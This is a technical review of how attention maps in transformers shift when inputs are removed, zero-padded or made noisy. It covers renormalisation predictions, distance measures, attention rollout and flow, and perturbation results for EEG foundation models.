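Researchers often perturb a whole region, such as the electrodes over one part of the scalp or a block of image patches, and want to know what happens to other regions. Let *m* be a region's total attention. Suppose a perturbation changes the total of region H and leaves all the scores outside H as they were. Every weight outside H then changes by the same factor. Together these weights made up everything that H did not have before, and they make up everything that H does not have now, which fixes the factor:

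$$m_R' = m_R\,\frac{1-m_H'}{1-m_H}$$

Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, derive the same rule in terms of the gain:

$$m_R' - m_R = m_R\,\frac{m_H - m_H'}{1-m_H}$$

H's share of the attention after the perturbation is read from the perturbed map, so the rule works for zero-padding and noise as well as removal, however the scores inside H changed. When A's weight fell from 0.665 to 0.212 in the example above, the other two weights were multiplied by 0.788/0.335, or 2.35, which correctly takes B from 0.245 to 0.576.

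The factor that scales the other weights can also be below 1. If noise raises a region's share from 0.40 to 0.55, every other weight falls by a quarter, and a map of the scalp will show attention decreasing in regions whose input did not change.

### The excess over the prediction

The prediction lets us split an observed shift into the part it explains and the remainder. For example, if five electrodes have weights of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, removing the first should divide the other weights by 0.60, giving about 0.33, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.08. If the map after removal shows 0.45, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.07 instead, the remainder is the difference between these weights and the predicted ones.

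| Electrode | Before | Predicted | Observed | Change from before | Excess over prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.45 | +0.25 | +0.117 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.30 | +0.10 | −0.033 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.18 | +0.03 | −0.070 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.07 | +0.02 | −0.013 |

Of the four remaining electrodes, only electrode 2 gained more attention than renormalisation alone would have given it. Its weight rose by 0.25, of which renormalisation accounts for 0.133, so only the other 0.117 needs another explanation. Comparing just the maps before and after suggests that all four electrodes took over some of the lost attention, but electrode 4's weight rose by much less than it would have if no score had changed.

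The excesses always add up to zero, so if one is positive, another must be negative. Electrodes 2 and 3 started with equal weights, and electrode 2 now has 1.5 times the weight of electrode 3, so its score is now higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Electrode 2 may have become a better match for the query. Its score may equally have stayed the same while the other three fell, in which case it would hardly be standing in for the missing electrode. The weights alone can't distinguish these cases, but saving the scores as well makes it possible.

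### Averaged maps can show a false excess

The formulas apply to one row of one head, but published attention maps usually average over many rows and heads. Širca and colleagues get one number per electrode by adding up the attention each token receives from all the others, then averaging over heads, time segments, trials and repeated training runs. Applying the removal formula to such an average can produce an excess where no score has changed.

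Two heads are enough to show it:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, intact | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Head 2, intact | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Average, intact | 0.425 | 0.15 | 0.425 |
| Head 1, A removed | – | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| Head 2, A removed | – | 0.158 | 0.842 |
| Average, A removed | – | 0.454 | 0.546 |
| Prediction from the intact average | – | 0.261 | 0.739 |

B seems to have an excess of 0.193, but every score is the same as before. The average across heads does not show that nearly all of A's attention was in the first head, where B was the main alternative. Nearly all of the redistribution therefore took place in that head.

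The remedy is to compute the prediction for each row and head, then average the predictions in the same way as the observed weights. The removed token's own row has to be left out of the intact map too, because the map computed after the removal has no matching row.

Leaving other tokens out of the comparison is less of a problem. Širca and colleagues exclude the classification token of NeuroRVQ, one of the six EEG models, from their maps. Excluding a token does not change the ratios between the other tokens' weights, so the removal formula still holds for those tokens if their weights are rescaled to sum to 1 in each row.

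### Scores stay fixed only in the first layer

In the first layer, a token's query and key depend only on its own input and position. Removing B cannot alter A's key, C's key or the classification token's query, so the classification token's scores for A and C do not change. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, uses this fact to calculate how a head's output responds to a change in one token. Only that token's score and value change, and the other weights change solely through the softmax sum. But under zero-padding or noise, the perturbed token also has a new query, so its own row of attention weights can change in any way.

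The steps before the first layer must also treat each token separately. Širca and colleagues partly ensure this by subtracting the average of all electrodes before the perturbation. If they silenced an electrode first, the average would change, and subtracting it would alter every other channel. Some models mix channels anyway, so their scores may change from the first layer. CBraMod, another of the six models, computes its position codes with a convolution, which combines neighbouring tokens. BrainOmni mixes all its channels when it compresses them.

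From the second layer on, the attention scores between the remaining tokens change in every transformer whose tokens exchange information. Removing a token changes what the others collect in the first layer, and they carry some of that information forward, so their queries and keys change too. Khemais notes that an intervention in one layer changes the input to later layers but not to earlier ones.

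Adding a second layer to the three-electrode model shows how much this can matter. In this layer, the classification token's query is the vector it collected in the first layer, which is (3.33, 0.91) on a vigorous right-hand trial. A's key is (0.3, 0) and C's is (0, 1), and we omit the division to keep the arithmetic short. A then scores 1.00 and C scores 0.91, so A has about 1.1 times C's weight. Removing B changes the collected vector to (4.40, 0.24) and the scores to 1.32 and 0.24. A now has about three times C's weight, whereas the ratio would have stayed at 1.1 if the scores were fixed.

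This excess reflects a change in the scores, but A's score rose only because A's weight had risen in the first layer. Renormalisation alone caused that earlier rise. An excess in a deep layer can therefore result from renormalisation in an earlier layer, and does not by itself indicate that the model has learned to compensate for a missing electrode.

Blocking a token in a single layer helps check the calculations. That layer receives the same inputs as in the intact run, so its attention map must shift exactly as the removal formula predicts. Any shift beyond that prediction points to an error in the code or the averaging, because a real excess cannot appear before the next layer.

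In later layers the prediction is an approximation, and few studies have tested how accurate it is. Kwak and colleagues found that predicted and observed changes in regional attention correlated at r = 0.409 in a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. This correlation is hard to interpret because, by their description, it compares averages over everything outside the perturbed region. The total attention gained there must equal the attention the region lost, so the predicted and observed averages should agree perfectly however the scores change.

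Their results for separate regions are more informative. The perturbed region was the tenth of the image with the most attention. Average attention rose by about 43% in the tenth that ranked next and by about 27% in the remaining four fifths. If the scores had stayed fixed, both would have risen by the same percentage, so the second tenth gained more than renormalisation explains. The maps came from the 29th layer, where the perturbation's effects on earlier layers could have changed the scores. The maps were also averages over all the heads in that layer, and this averaging may have produced some of the excess.

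## Comparing attention maps layer by layer

A model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces more than nine million attention weights for an input of 256 tokens. To compare an intact run with a perturbed one, researchers reduce those weights to a few numbers per layer. This reduction can hide changes, depending on what the researchers add up, what they average, and in which order.

### From a table of weights to one number per channel

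For each EEG channel *c* in each layer, Širca and colleagues average the column sums of the channel's tokens over X trials, H heads and T time segments:

$$m_c = \frac{1}{XHT}\sum_{x=1}^{X}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i}\alpha^{(x,h)}_{i,(c,t)}$$

where *i* runs over all the tokens that collect information. The published maps also average over ten models, each trained on a different split of the people in the dataset. Dividing a map by its total gives shares that sum to 1, which most measures of change require.

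Summing a column of an attention map discards which tokens the attention came from. This matters most in the last layer of a model whose classifier uses only the classification token. The other tokens' rows in that layer have no effect on the answer, yet they make up nearly all of the column sum, so the classification token's row is a better map.

Averaging over time similarly hides when an electrode receives attention. A burst just after the cue looks the same as a little attention throughout.

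Averaging over trials makes attention look more evenly spread than it is. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, measured the largest distance between any two rows of an attention map in DINOv2-B, a 12-layer vision transformer. The scale runs from 0 (all rows identical) to 1 (no overlap). For a typical single image, the distance was between 0.43 and 0.94, depending on the layer. After averaging the maps of 512 images, it was between 0.19 and 0.78.

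Averaging over heads can hide a change completely:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, intact | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Head 1, perturbed | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Head 2, intact | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Head 2, perturbed | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average, intact | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average, perturbed | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Averaging attention maps before comparing them can hide changes. If each head moves 40% of its attention but the shifts cancel out, the average stays the same, yet the layer's output may change a great deal because each head has its own value matrix. Computing the change for each head and trial separately, then averaging the changes, avoids this problem. However, distances are never negative, so random fluctuations add up instead of cancelling. The average distance is therefore above zero for almost any perturbation and has to be compared with a control.

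### Four measures of change

Let *p* be the shares of attention in the intact run and *q* the shares in the perturbed run. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two maps have the same proportions and 0 when they have no token in common:

$$\cos(p,q)=\frac{\sum_j p_j q_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}}$$

Total variation distance is the share of attention that has moved:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_j |p_j-q_j|$$

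Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each map with the average of the two, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{m_j}+\tfrac12\sum_j q_j\ln\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

Entropy measures how widely a single map spreads its attention, so the change is the difference between two entropies:

$$H(p)=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$$

Three invented examples show how much the measures can differ. In the first, the token with 0.90 of the attention is an attention sink. The second is the same change with the sink left out and the other weights rescaled.

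| Intact → perturbed | Cosine similarity | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) → (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) | 0.996 | 0.06 | 0.019 | 0 |
| (0.80, 0.20) → (0.20, 0.80) | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.193 | 0 |
| (0.80, 0.20) → (0.50, 0.50) | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.051 | +0.193 |

Cosine similarity depends mainly on the largest weights, so it is almost 1 when the sink is included, even though the other two tokens have swapped places. Such sinks are common in trained models. Rola cites an earlier finding that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of the language model BERT goes to a separator token. Leaving out special tokens before averaging gives a different result from leaving them out afterwards, so a study should state which it did.

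Total variation is the easiest measure to interpret, but it treats a rise from 0.02 to 0.08 the same as a rise from 0.42 to 0.48, although the first is a fourfold increase. If all the remaining attention is on one other token, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.010 for the first change and 0.002 for the second. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.693), whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence can become infinite when a removed token's weight falls to 0. However, its values have no simple meaning, and for small changes, moving twice as much attention gives about four times the divergence.

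Entropy is useful for detecting attention that has become more diffuse, but it does not change when two tokens swap weights. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of attended tokens, which rises from 1.65 to 2 in the last example. The maximum entropy is the logarithm of the number of tokens, so removing tokens lowers it. Dividing the entropy by this maximum makes maps of different lengths easier to compare.

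None of the four measures accounts for position, so they give the same result whether attention moves to the next electrode or to the other side of the head. Testing for a move to neighbours requires adding up the change in attention over a region chosen in advance.

When a token is removed, renormalising the remaining attention weights alone produces a total variation distance from the intact map equal to the removed token's weight. The perturbed map therefore needs to be compared with the map expected from renormalisation alone, as well as with the intact map.

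### Reallocation between segments of text

Single tokens are a poor unit for comparing prompts, because a paraphrase can change the number and order of the words. Li and colleagues therefore work with segments, which in their experiments are stretches of text between punctuation marks. For an output segment *u* and a source segment *g*, they define

$$C_{ug}=\frac{1}{|u|}\sum_{i\in u}\sum_{j\in g}\alpha_{ij}$$

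The entry for *u* and *g* is the attention that the average token in *u* gives to the whole of *g*. Reallocation is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the rows for *u* in the clean and perturbed runs. Suppose a clause in a summary gives 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention to three sentences of an article. If a typo in the first sentence changes this to 30%, 60% and 10%, the reallocation is 0.051.

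The comparison needs the same output segment in both runs, but a model given two versions of an article usually writes two different summaries. One solution is to feed the model the same output text in both runs, as Li and colleagues do with the reference summary when they measure changes in meaning during training.

They also split the change in what an output segment collects, *z*, into two parts, where $\bar v_g$ is the average value vector of source segment *g* and a prime marks the perturbed run:

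$$z_u'-z_u\approx\sum_g (C_{ug}'-C_{ug})\,\bar v_g+\sum_g C_{ug}'\,(\bar v_g'-\bar v_g)$$

The first sum is the effect of reallocation, and the second is the effect of changed content. A misspelt drug name could alter the summary through the second sum alone, which is one reason for the caution that reallocation is not a complete causal explanation. The model's output also depends on the steps after attention.

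Li and colleagues test a fine-tuning method that penalises the output segments whose meaning changes most and limits how far training can alter the queries and keys. When they used it on BART-base, a small language model, paraphrasing news articles changed the summaries' word overlap with the reference by 0.6%, compared with 1.8% for SMART, an earlier method. But the summaries' meaning changed slightly more than with SMART (0.447 against 0.418, where 0 means no change). These results concern the robustness of the fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues report no measurements of attention reallocation and leave direct measurement to future work, so whether reallocation is greater where a summary goes wrong remains untested.

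### What a token still holds after several layers

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much the inputs mix with depth in 12-layer BERT. They trained a linear transformation to turn a token's vector in a given layer back into its input vector, then checked whether the result was closer to that token's input vector than to any other in the same text. This was true for 93% of tokens even in the last layer.

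They also used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each vector. After the first layer, the median contribution of a token's own input was 30.6%. It fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the token's own input in 30% of cases.

The two results are compatible, because recognising which word a vector came from takes much less information than the vector holds. The second result matters more for attention maps. If a late layer puts a weight of 0.3 on B's position, the vector there may get only a tenth of its content from B. Brunner and colleagues therefore criticise adding up the attention to one position over several layers, since the vector at that position may contain a different mixture of words in each layer.

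In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) studied how small input changes affect each layer of a version of BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They replaced one token at a time with the most similar one in the vocabulary. The distance between the vectors of the clean and perturbed runs grew with depth, except in the last layer.

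In one review, the vector for "ashamed" stayed closest to that word's input vector up to layer 9, but from layer 10 on it was closer to the separator token's. Conti and colleagues compared the vectors directly, without a trained transformation like the one Brunner and colleagues used, so the word may still have been recoverable.

Brunner and colleagues also proved that, when the tokens sufficiently outnumber the entries in a head's value vectors (64 in BERT), different attention weights can generally give exactly the same output. In the simplest case, two tokens have the same value vector, and moving weight from one to the other changes the map but not the output. Some of the measured difference between two maps may therefore have no effect on the model. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that this analysis largely ignores the size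 of the key vector, which may prevent a head from producing some of the alternative weights.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested whether raw attention identifies important words in a six-layer model. The model received a sentence up to its verb and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with the token for unknown words, which they call blank-out, and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. They then compared the ranking of words by this change with the ranking by the classification token's attention. A correlation of 1 means the same ranking, and the figures are averages over 2,000 sentences:

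| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention agreed well with blank-out only in the first layer. Rollout and flow are Abnar and Zuidema's two methods for tracing attention in a deep layer back to the inputs. Rollout has three steps:

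1. Average the attention maps of all the heads in each layer.
2. Average the result with a table in which every token gives all its attention to itself. This represents the residual connection.
3. Multiply the tables of successive layers. Each entry of the product adds up all the paths from an input to a later token, and the strength of a path is the product of the weights along it.

This example has two layers and three tokens: electrodes A and B and a classification token, T. The first three rows are from layer 1 and the last is from layer 2.

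| Collecting token | Raw weights for A, B, T | After adding the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| A, layer 1 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| B, layer 1 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 |
| T, layer 1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |
| T, layer 2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.05, 0.55 |

T can collect B's input by three routes, with a share of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 through A's position, 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 through B's own position, and 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055 through T's earlier state, for a total of 0.255. The same calculation gives 0.415 for A and 0.33 for T. Much of what T collects from A's position came from B, so A has only about 1.6 times the weight of B in the rollout, compared with eight times in the raw map of layer 2.

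Attention flow uses the same adjusted weights but treats them as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. For B, the three routes carry 0.4, 0.05 and 0.1, which gives a flow of 0.55. For A, the flow is 0.4 + 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.75. Flow is calculated separately for each input, so the results need not sum to 1. With more layers, paths share pipes, and finding the largest possible flow requires an algorithm whose running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

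The good results with the verb model did not carry over to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of sentences. Abnar and Zuidema compared all three methods with gradients instead of blank-out on this model and found correlations between 0.08 and 0.14. They also warn that attention rollout and attention flow favour the first tokens in decoders, the type of transformer behind most chatbots, because later tokens can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. The attention weights need adjusting for this before either method is used on a decoder.

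*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) describes rollout's equal split between attention and the residual connection as unjustified. Its alternative, value zeroing, sets one token's value vector to zero within a layer and measures how much the other tokens' outputs change. The queries and keys stay the same, so the layer's attention weights do too. The paper avoids deleting inputs because deletion would also change the attention. A study of attention shifts measures that change, but it can also use value zeroing to help check whether the content at a position matters.

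Mondal and Jagtap report that, for vision transformers, rollout gives noisy maps that do not depend on the class. If a picture contains a cat and a dog, rollout gives the same map for both classes because it uses only attention weights, not the classifier's output.

Multiplying many tables can also make all the rows of a rollout alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, prove that if the largest total variation distance between any two rows is small, every row is close to one shared profile, the column sums divided by the number of tokens. In their models, which predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. Trained and untrained models had different profiles, but Biccari and colleagues stress that a shared profile is not in itself evidence of learning. They use rollout as a diagnostic, not as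 a causal explanation.

Rola found an extreme case in the 24-layer DINOv2-L. In its rollout, averaged over 512 images, the largest distance between two rows was only 0.0022. If the network mixed tokens as rollout assumes, every patch would end up with almost the same content. Yet the patches support tasks such as outlining objects and estimating depth at each pixel, which would be impossible if they were interchangeable. The parts that rollout leaves out or simplifies, such as the value matrices, the feed-forward networks and the true strength of the residual connections, must therefore keep the patches distinct.

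Each layer's rollout also includes all the earlier layers, which is a further drawback for perturbation studies because a shift in layer 3 will usually affect the rollout of every later layer. Raw maps are therefore better for finding where attention changes, while rollout gives at best a rough estimate of which inputs are involved.

### A protocol with controls

1. Select the trials before perturbing anything, and use the same ones in every condition.
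2. For each trial, layer and head, measure the distance between the intact and perturbed maps. After a removal, also measure the distance from the renormalisation prediction. Average the distances last.
3. Apply perturbations of the same kind and size to other parts of the input.
4. Measure how much the maps of clean trials differ from one another.
5. If the perturbation involves random noise, repeat it with new noise.

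Selecting trials separately in each condition can create a difference where none exists. Širca and colleagues based their attribution maps under perturbation only on correctly classified trials in the top quarter for confidence within each condition. They warn that the selected trials may therefore differ between conditions, and that the maps do not show what happens when the model fails. If researchers keep the same trials across conditions, they can report separately on those the model still gets right and those it now gets wrong.

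A control perturbation should cover as many tokens as the main one. If the perturbation removes tokens, the control tokens should also have received a similar share of the attention before removal, since that share determines how much attention renormalisation moves to the remaining tokens. Širca and colleagues define a control region for each task where they expect no useful signal. That expectation can be wrong, so adding several randomly chosen control regions is safer.

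Suppose perturbing the electrodes over the motor areas moves 12% of the attention in layer 9, while perturbing control regions moves 8% to 15%. In layer 4, the same perturbations move 9% and 2% to 3%, respectively. The motor shift is larger in layer 9, but only the layer 4 shift is specific to the motor areas, because it exceeds the control range. Small changes can grow with depth, so each layer needs its own controls.

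Running a model twice on the same trial normally gives the same map, so ordinary variation has to be measured across different trials. Comparing clean trials of the same class and person gives a baseline for judging the size of a shift. If such trials typically differ by 30%, a shift of 9% is within the normal range, though it may still be real if it goes in the same direction on nearly every trial. For averaged maps, one can repeatedly split the clean trials into random halves and compare the halves' averages. A study that uses several trained models should compare each model with itself before averaging, as Širca and colleagues do for accuracy.

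An untrained copy of the network is a useful extra control, similar to Biccari and colleagues' comparison. If its attention shifts in the same way as the trained network's, the architecture alone may be responsible.

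## What happened when EEG electrodes were silenced or made noisy

An EEG electrode records a mixture of activity from the surrounding brain areas, because the skull and scalp spread the currents, and it also picks up voltages from the eyes and muscles. Many tasks still change the signal in a typical place on the scalp. Moving a hand mainly changes the rhythms over the centre of the head, while looking at a flashing symbol changes the signal at the back.

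Researchers who perturb an EEG model can check the results against an outside expectation. Širca and colleagues relied on such an expectation in their study of EEG foundation models, networks trained on large collections of unlabelled recordings and then fine-tuned for particular tasks. They measured accuracy under perturbation for nearly all their models and plotted attribution and attention maps for some.

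### Six models, ten datasets and no retraining

The six foundation models are BIOT, LaBraM, CBraMod, NeuroRVQ, REVE and BrainOmni. The baseline, EEGNet, is a convolutional network with about 3,400 parameters, compared with 69 million in REVE. Four of the ten datasets concern real or imagined movements, and two concern sleep. The other four cover responses to a visual target, working memory, open or closed eyes, and seizures. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, had eight datasets, and the October 2026 revision has ten.

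Širca and colleagues trained each model ten times on clean recordings, each time holding out a different group of people for testing. They perturbed only the test recordings, adding the same noise and silencing the same electrodes for every model. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of each class's accuracy, so guessing gives 50% with two classes and 25% with four. Losses in accuracy are in percentage points.

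Some of the datasets are poor tests of reliance. On the memory task, the models scored only 51% to 60% on clean data, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose. One sleep dataset has only two electrodes, and silencing either one reduced every model tested to chance. The paper's averages leave out sleep but include memory, which makes the average losses look smaller. BIOT was at or near chance on most tasks even with clean data, so the perturbation results cover only the other five foundation models and EEGNet.

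### Silencing half of the electrodes

In the most severe version of random dropout, each electrode had a 50% chance of being silenced. "Half" is therefore approximate: the draw silenced 38 of 78 electrodes in one movement dataset and 7 of 19 in the seizure dataset. Zero-padding those electrodes cost BrainOmni 12.8 points on average, while removing them cost 2.4. NeuroRVQ lost 11.9 points with zero-padding and 4.8 with removal. (The May version, which had no seizure data, gives 13.3 and 2.4 for BrainOmni, and 13.3 and 5.3 for NeuroRVQ.)

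Both runs take away the same electrodes, so about four fifths of BrainOmni's loss and three fifths of NeuroRVQ's came from the flat signals that the models received instead. The difference varies widely between tasks:

| Points lost, zero-padded → removed | Movement | Visual target | Eyes open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainOmni | 20.4 → 5.6 | 19.1 → 0.3 | 20.8 → 1.1 |
| NeuroRVQ | 35.1 → 18.8 | 10.1 → 3.7 | 6.2 → 1.4 |
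| LaBraM | 25.9 → 9.0 | 9.1 → 2.2 | 3.5 → 0.8 |
| REVE | 12.3 → 10.0 | 9.7 → 0.2 | 6.6 → 8.7 |

BrainOmni seems to rely on the missing electrodes for all three tasks when they are zero-padded, but hardly relies on them for two of the three when they are removed. REVE benefits least from removal and does slightly worse with it than with zero-padding on the eyes task. Širca and colleagues suggest that REVE handles zeros well because its original training included missing channels.

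The results depend partly on which electrodes were drawn. Each dataset has one fixed set of silenced electrodes at each level, which makes the comparison between models fair, but a different set could have reduced performance more or less. The 38 electrodes silenced in the movement dataset included several over the motor areas, among them Cz at the top of the head. Repeating the test with new draws would show how much the results vary.

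The models rank differently under noise. With white noise on all channels at −5 dB, BrainOmni was by far the most robust. It lost 8.5 points on the movement task, while the others lost between 33.9 and 43.0. Širca and colleagues offer three possible reasons, but have not separated their effects. BrainOmni compresses its channels into 16 latent variables, it replaces each token's vector with the nearest entry from a learned list (which may clean up small errors), and its original training included magnetic as well as electrical recordings. A robustness score for one perturbation is therefore a poor guide to robustness under another, and neither score can be used to rank the models by how much they rely on particular electrodes.

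### Primary and control regions

Širca and colleagues also tested whether a model relies on the electrodes that neuroscientists would expect to matter, which random dropout cannot show. For each task, they defined a primary region, where they expected the useful signal, and a control region, where they expected none. In the movement tasks, the primary region covers the central electrodes and those just behind them on both sides, and the control region combines the forehead with the middle of the back of the head. In the visual task, the primary region is the middle of the back of the head. In the task with open and closed eyes, it includes both the forehead, which picks up blinks, and the back of the head, where a strong rhythm appears when people close their eyes.

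They zero-padded one region at a time:

| Points lost, primary / control | Movement | Imagined movement | Visual target | Eyes open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVE | 23.5 / 0.7 | 5.0 / 1.0 | 14.1 / 0.9 | 13.1 / −0.9 |
| LaBraM | 32.3 / 5.5 | 4.4 / 4.5 | 15.7 / 1.1 | 8.2 / 0.7 |
| NeuroRVQ | 25.7 / 4.4 | 6.9 / 3.6 | 17.6 / 2.3 | 7.4 / 3.8 |
| BrainOmni | 24.7 / 6.0 | 5.9 / 4.5 | 7.5 / 5.2 | 25.8 / 13.2 |
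| CBraMod | 25.1 / 9.7 | 13.4 / 7.3 | 14.6 / 3.6 | 19.3 / 19.3 |
| EEGNet | 30.5 / 9.4 | 12.1 / 1.7 | 16.3 / 0.4 | 15.5 / −2.8 |

A negative loss is a gain. The primary region mattered more in 22 of the 24 comparisons. The exceptions are LaBraM on imagined movement, where the losses for the two regions were almost the same, and CBraMod on the eyes task, where they were exactly the same.

The regions differ in size, which affects how strong the evidence in each column is. By the paper's definitions, the primary region for movement has up to 23 electrodes and the control region up to 15, depending on the cap. Silencing more electrodes could therefore explain part of the difference in the first column, but hardly a ratio of 23.5 to 0.7. The visual task is the table's best evidence that location matters, because its primary region is smaller than its control region (up to 7 electrodes against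 up to 16) and silencing it still reduced performance more in every model.

Removing electrodes separates the effects of the primary and control regions more clearly than zero-padding them. On the movement task, removing the primary region lowered the score of BrainOmni by 12.1 points, NeuroRVQ by 16.3, REVE by 17.6 and LaBraM by 23.9. Removing the control region lowered none of their scores by more than 0.2 points. The four models' losses of up to 6.0 points when the control region was zero-padded were therefore a reaction to the zeros. For the primary region, between 49% and 75% of the zero-padding loss remained under removal, depending on the model. This is direct evidence that the four models rely on the motor electrodes.

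BrainOmni's loss of 25.8 points on the eyes task, the largest in that column, shrinks to 3.2 when the region is removed. CBraMod's equal losses on the same task may have a similar cause, but CBraMod needs a fixed set of channels, so nobody can check this by removing a region.

### Two datasets in which the control regions mattered more

Two of the movement datasets come from PhysioNet, a public archive, and have 103 participants each. On the imagined-movement dataset, silencing the control region lowered performance more than silencing the motor region in all six models. LaBraM, for example, dropped 8.3 points without the control region and 2.4 without the motor region. On the real-movement dataset, silencing the control region lowered performance more in three of the six models.

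Širca and colleagues call this reversal unexpected and explain it by eye movements, which an earlier study had found to contaminate these recordings. During the experiment, a target on the screen shows which movement to make. If people glance at the target, electrodes on the forehead record the direction of the glance, and a model can use that instead of the motor signal. They exclude both datasets from their attribution and attention analyses.

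With imagined movements, the reversal persisted when the electrodes were removed instead of zero-padded, so it is not a side effect of zero-padding. Removing the control region still reduced performance more in all four models that allow removal (6.1 points against 1.3 in NeuroRVQ), which shows that the models use something in that region. It is less certain that this signal comes from the eyes, because the region also includes electrodes over the visual areas at the back of the head, and the brain's response to a target on the left may differ from its response to one on the right. Silencing the forehead and the back of the head separately would help distinguish eye signals from visual responses.

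Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues studied LaBraM in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026), using only the left-fist and right-fist recordings from the same PhysioNet collection. They used relevance propagation, after checking on a separate heartbeat-detection task that it singled out the electrode nearest the heart. Two of their five fine-tuned models scored above 70% on new people, and the other three were close to guessing. Relevance was concentrated around the eyes in the three models that failed, but in the two that succeeded it was highest at the temples and the sides of the forehead, which are closer to areas linked with eye movements than to the hand areas.

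This only partly supports the explanation. Eye signals in the failed models did not help with new people, but the control regions in the other study must have, because silencing them lowered accuracy on people the models had never seen. The successful models are the closer parallel, but Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues say only that these models may rely on brain activity related to eye movements.

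The two datasets show why controls matter for this method. Someone who took the region labels as the truth would have concluded that the perturbation test failed, when it may have correctly detected a shortcut.

### Noise on chosen channels and on random ones

Perturbing a region can also lower a model's performance because the noise itself is unusual, regardless of the region. *EEG-FM-Audit* (Wang, Yang and Coyle, 2026) tested for this by adding the same noise to randomly chosen channels, equal in number to the targeted ones. The test used TUEV, a clinical dataset of five-second recordings that a model sorts into six types of event, three of them linked to epilepsy. The targeted channels were frontal for LaBraM and a convolutional network called TS-SEFFNet, and temporal (at the sides of the head) for two other models.

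The noise had 0.5 or 2.0 times the standard deviation of the signal, which corresponds to signal-to-noise ratios of about 6 and −6 dB. The table gives the average loss over five training runs:

| Points lost | LaBraM | NeuroGPT | MSCFormer | TS-SEFFNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted channels, weaker noise | 27.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Random channels, weaker noise | 9.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Targeted channels, stronger noise | 25.3 | 19.3 | 9.7 | 21.0 |
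| Random channels, stronger noise | 22.7 | 18.7 | 6.3 | 14.2 |

In every model, the weaker noise reduced accuracy at least 2.7 times as much when applied to the targeted channels as when applied to random ones. Noise on the targeted channels halved LaBraM's accuracy from about 55%. With the stronger noise, the gap between LaBraM's losses on targeted and random channels shrank from 17.9 points to 2.6, almost entirely because noise on random channels reduced accuracy much more than before. NeuroGPT, another foundation model, lost nearly the same amount of accuracy whether the stronger noise was on targeted or random channels. Strong noise mostly tests how well a model withstands corruption on any channel, so a test of regional reliance should start with weak noise and increase it in steps.

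The weaker-noise result is limited evidence that the models rely on particular brain areas. The target region differs between models, and if Wang and colleagues chose the region that had already shown the largest loss for each model, that selection explains some of the gap between targeted and random channels. Their significance tests also compare each perturbation with clean data and do not test that gap.

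Wang and colleagues connect the frontal and temporal channels with epilepsy, but this interpretation is also open to question. One of the six event types is eye movement, whose signal is strongest at the forehead, so LaBraM may need the frontal channels mainly to recognise that type. Accuracy for each event type would show whether it does.

### Attribution maps after noise substitution

On clean data, relevance in most of the models was concentrated where neuroscience would predict, over the central electrodes for movement and at the back of the head for the visual task. BrainOmni's maps were the most diffuse. Relevance propagation failed in BrainOmni and NeuroRVQ (in NeuroRVQ, the values grew about a hundredfold at every layer), so Širca and colleagues used the gradient multiplied by the input for those two. In the models where both methods worked, the two methods' electrode rankings correlated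 at 0.81 to 0.98.

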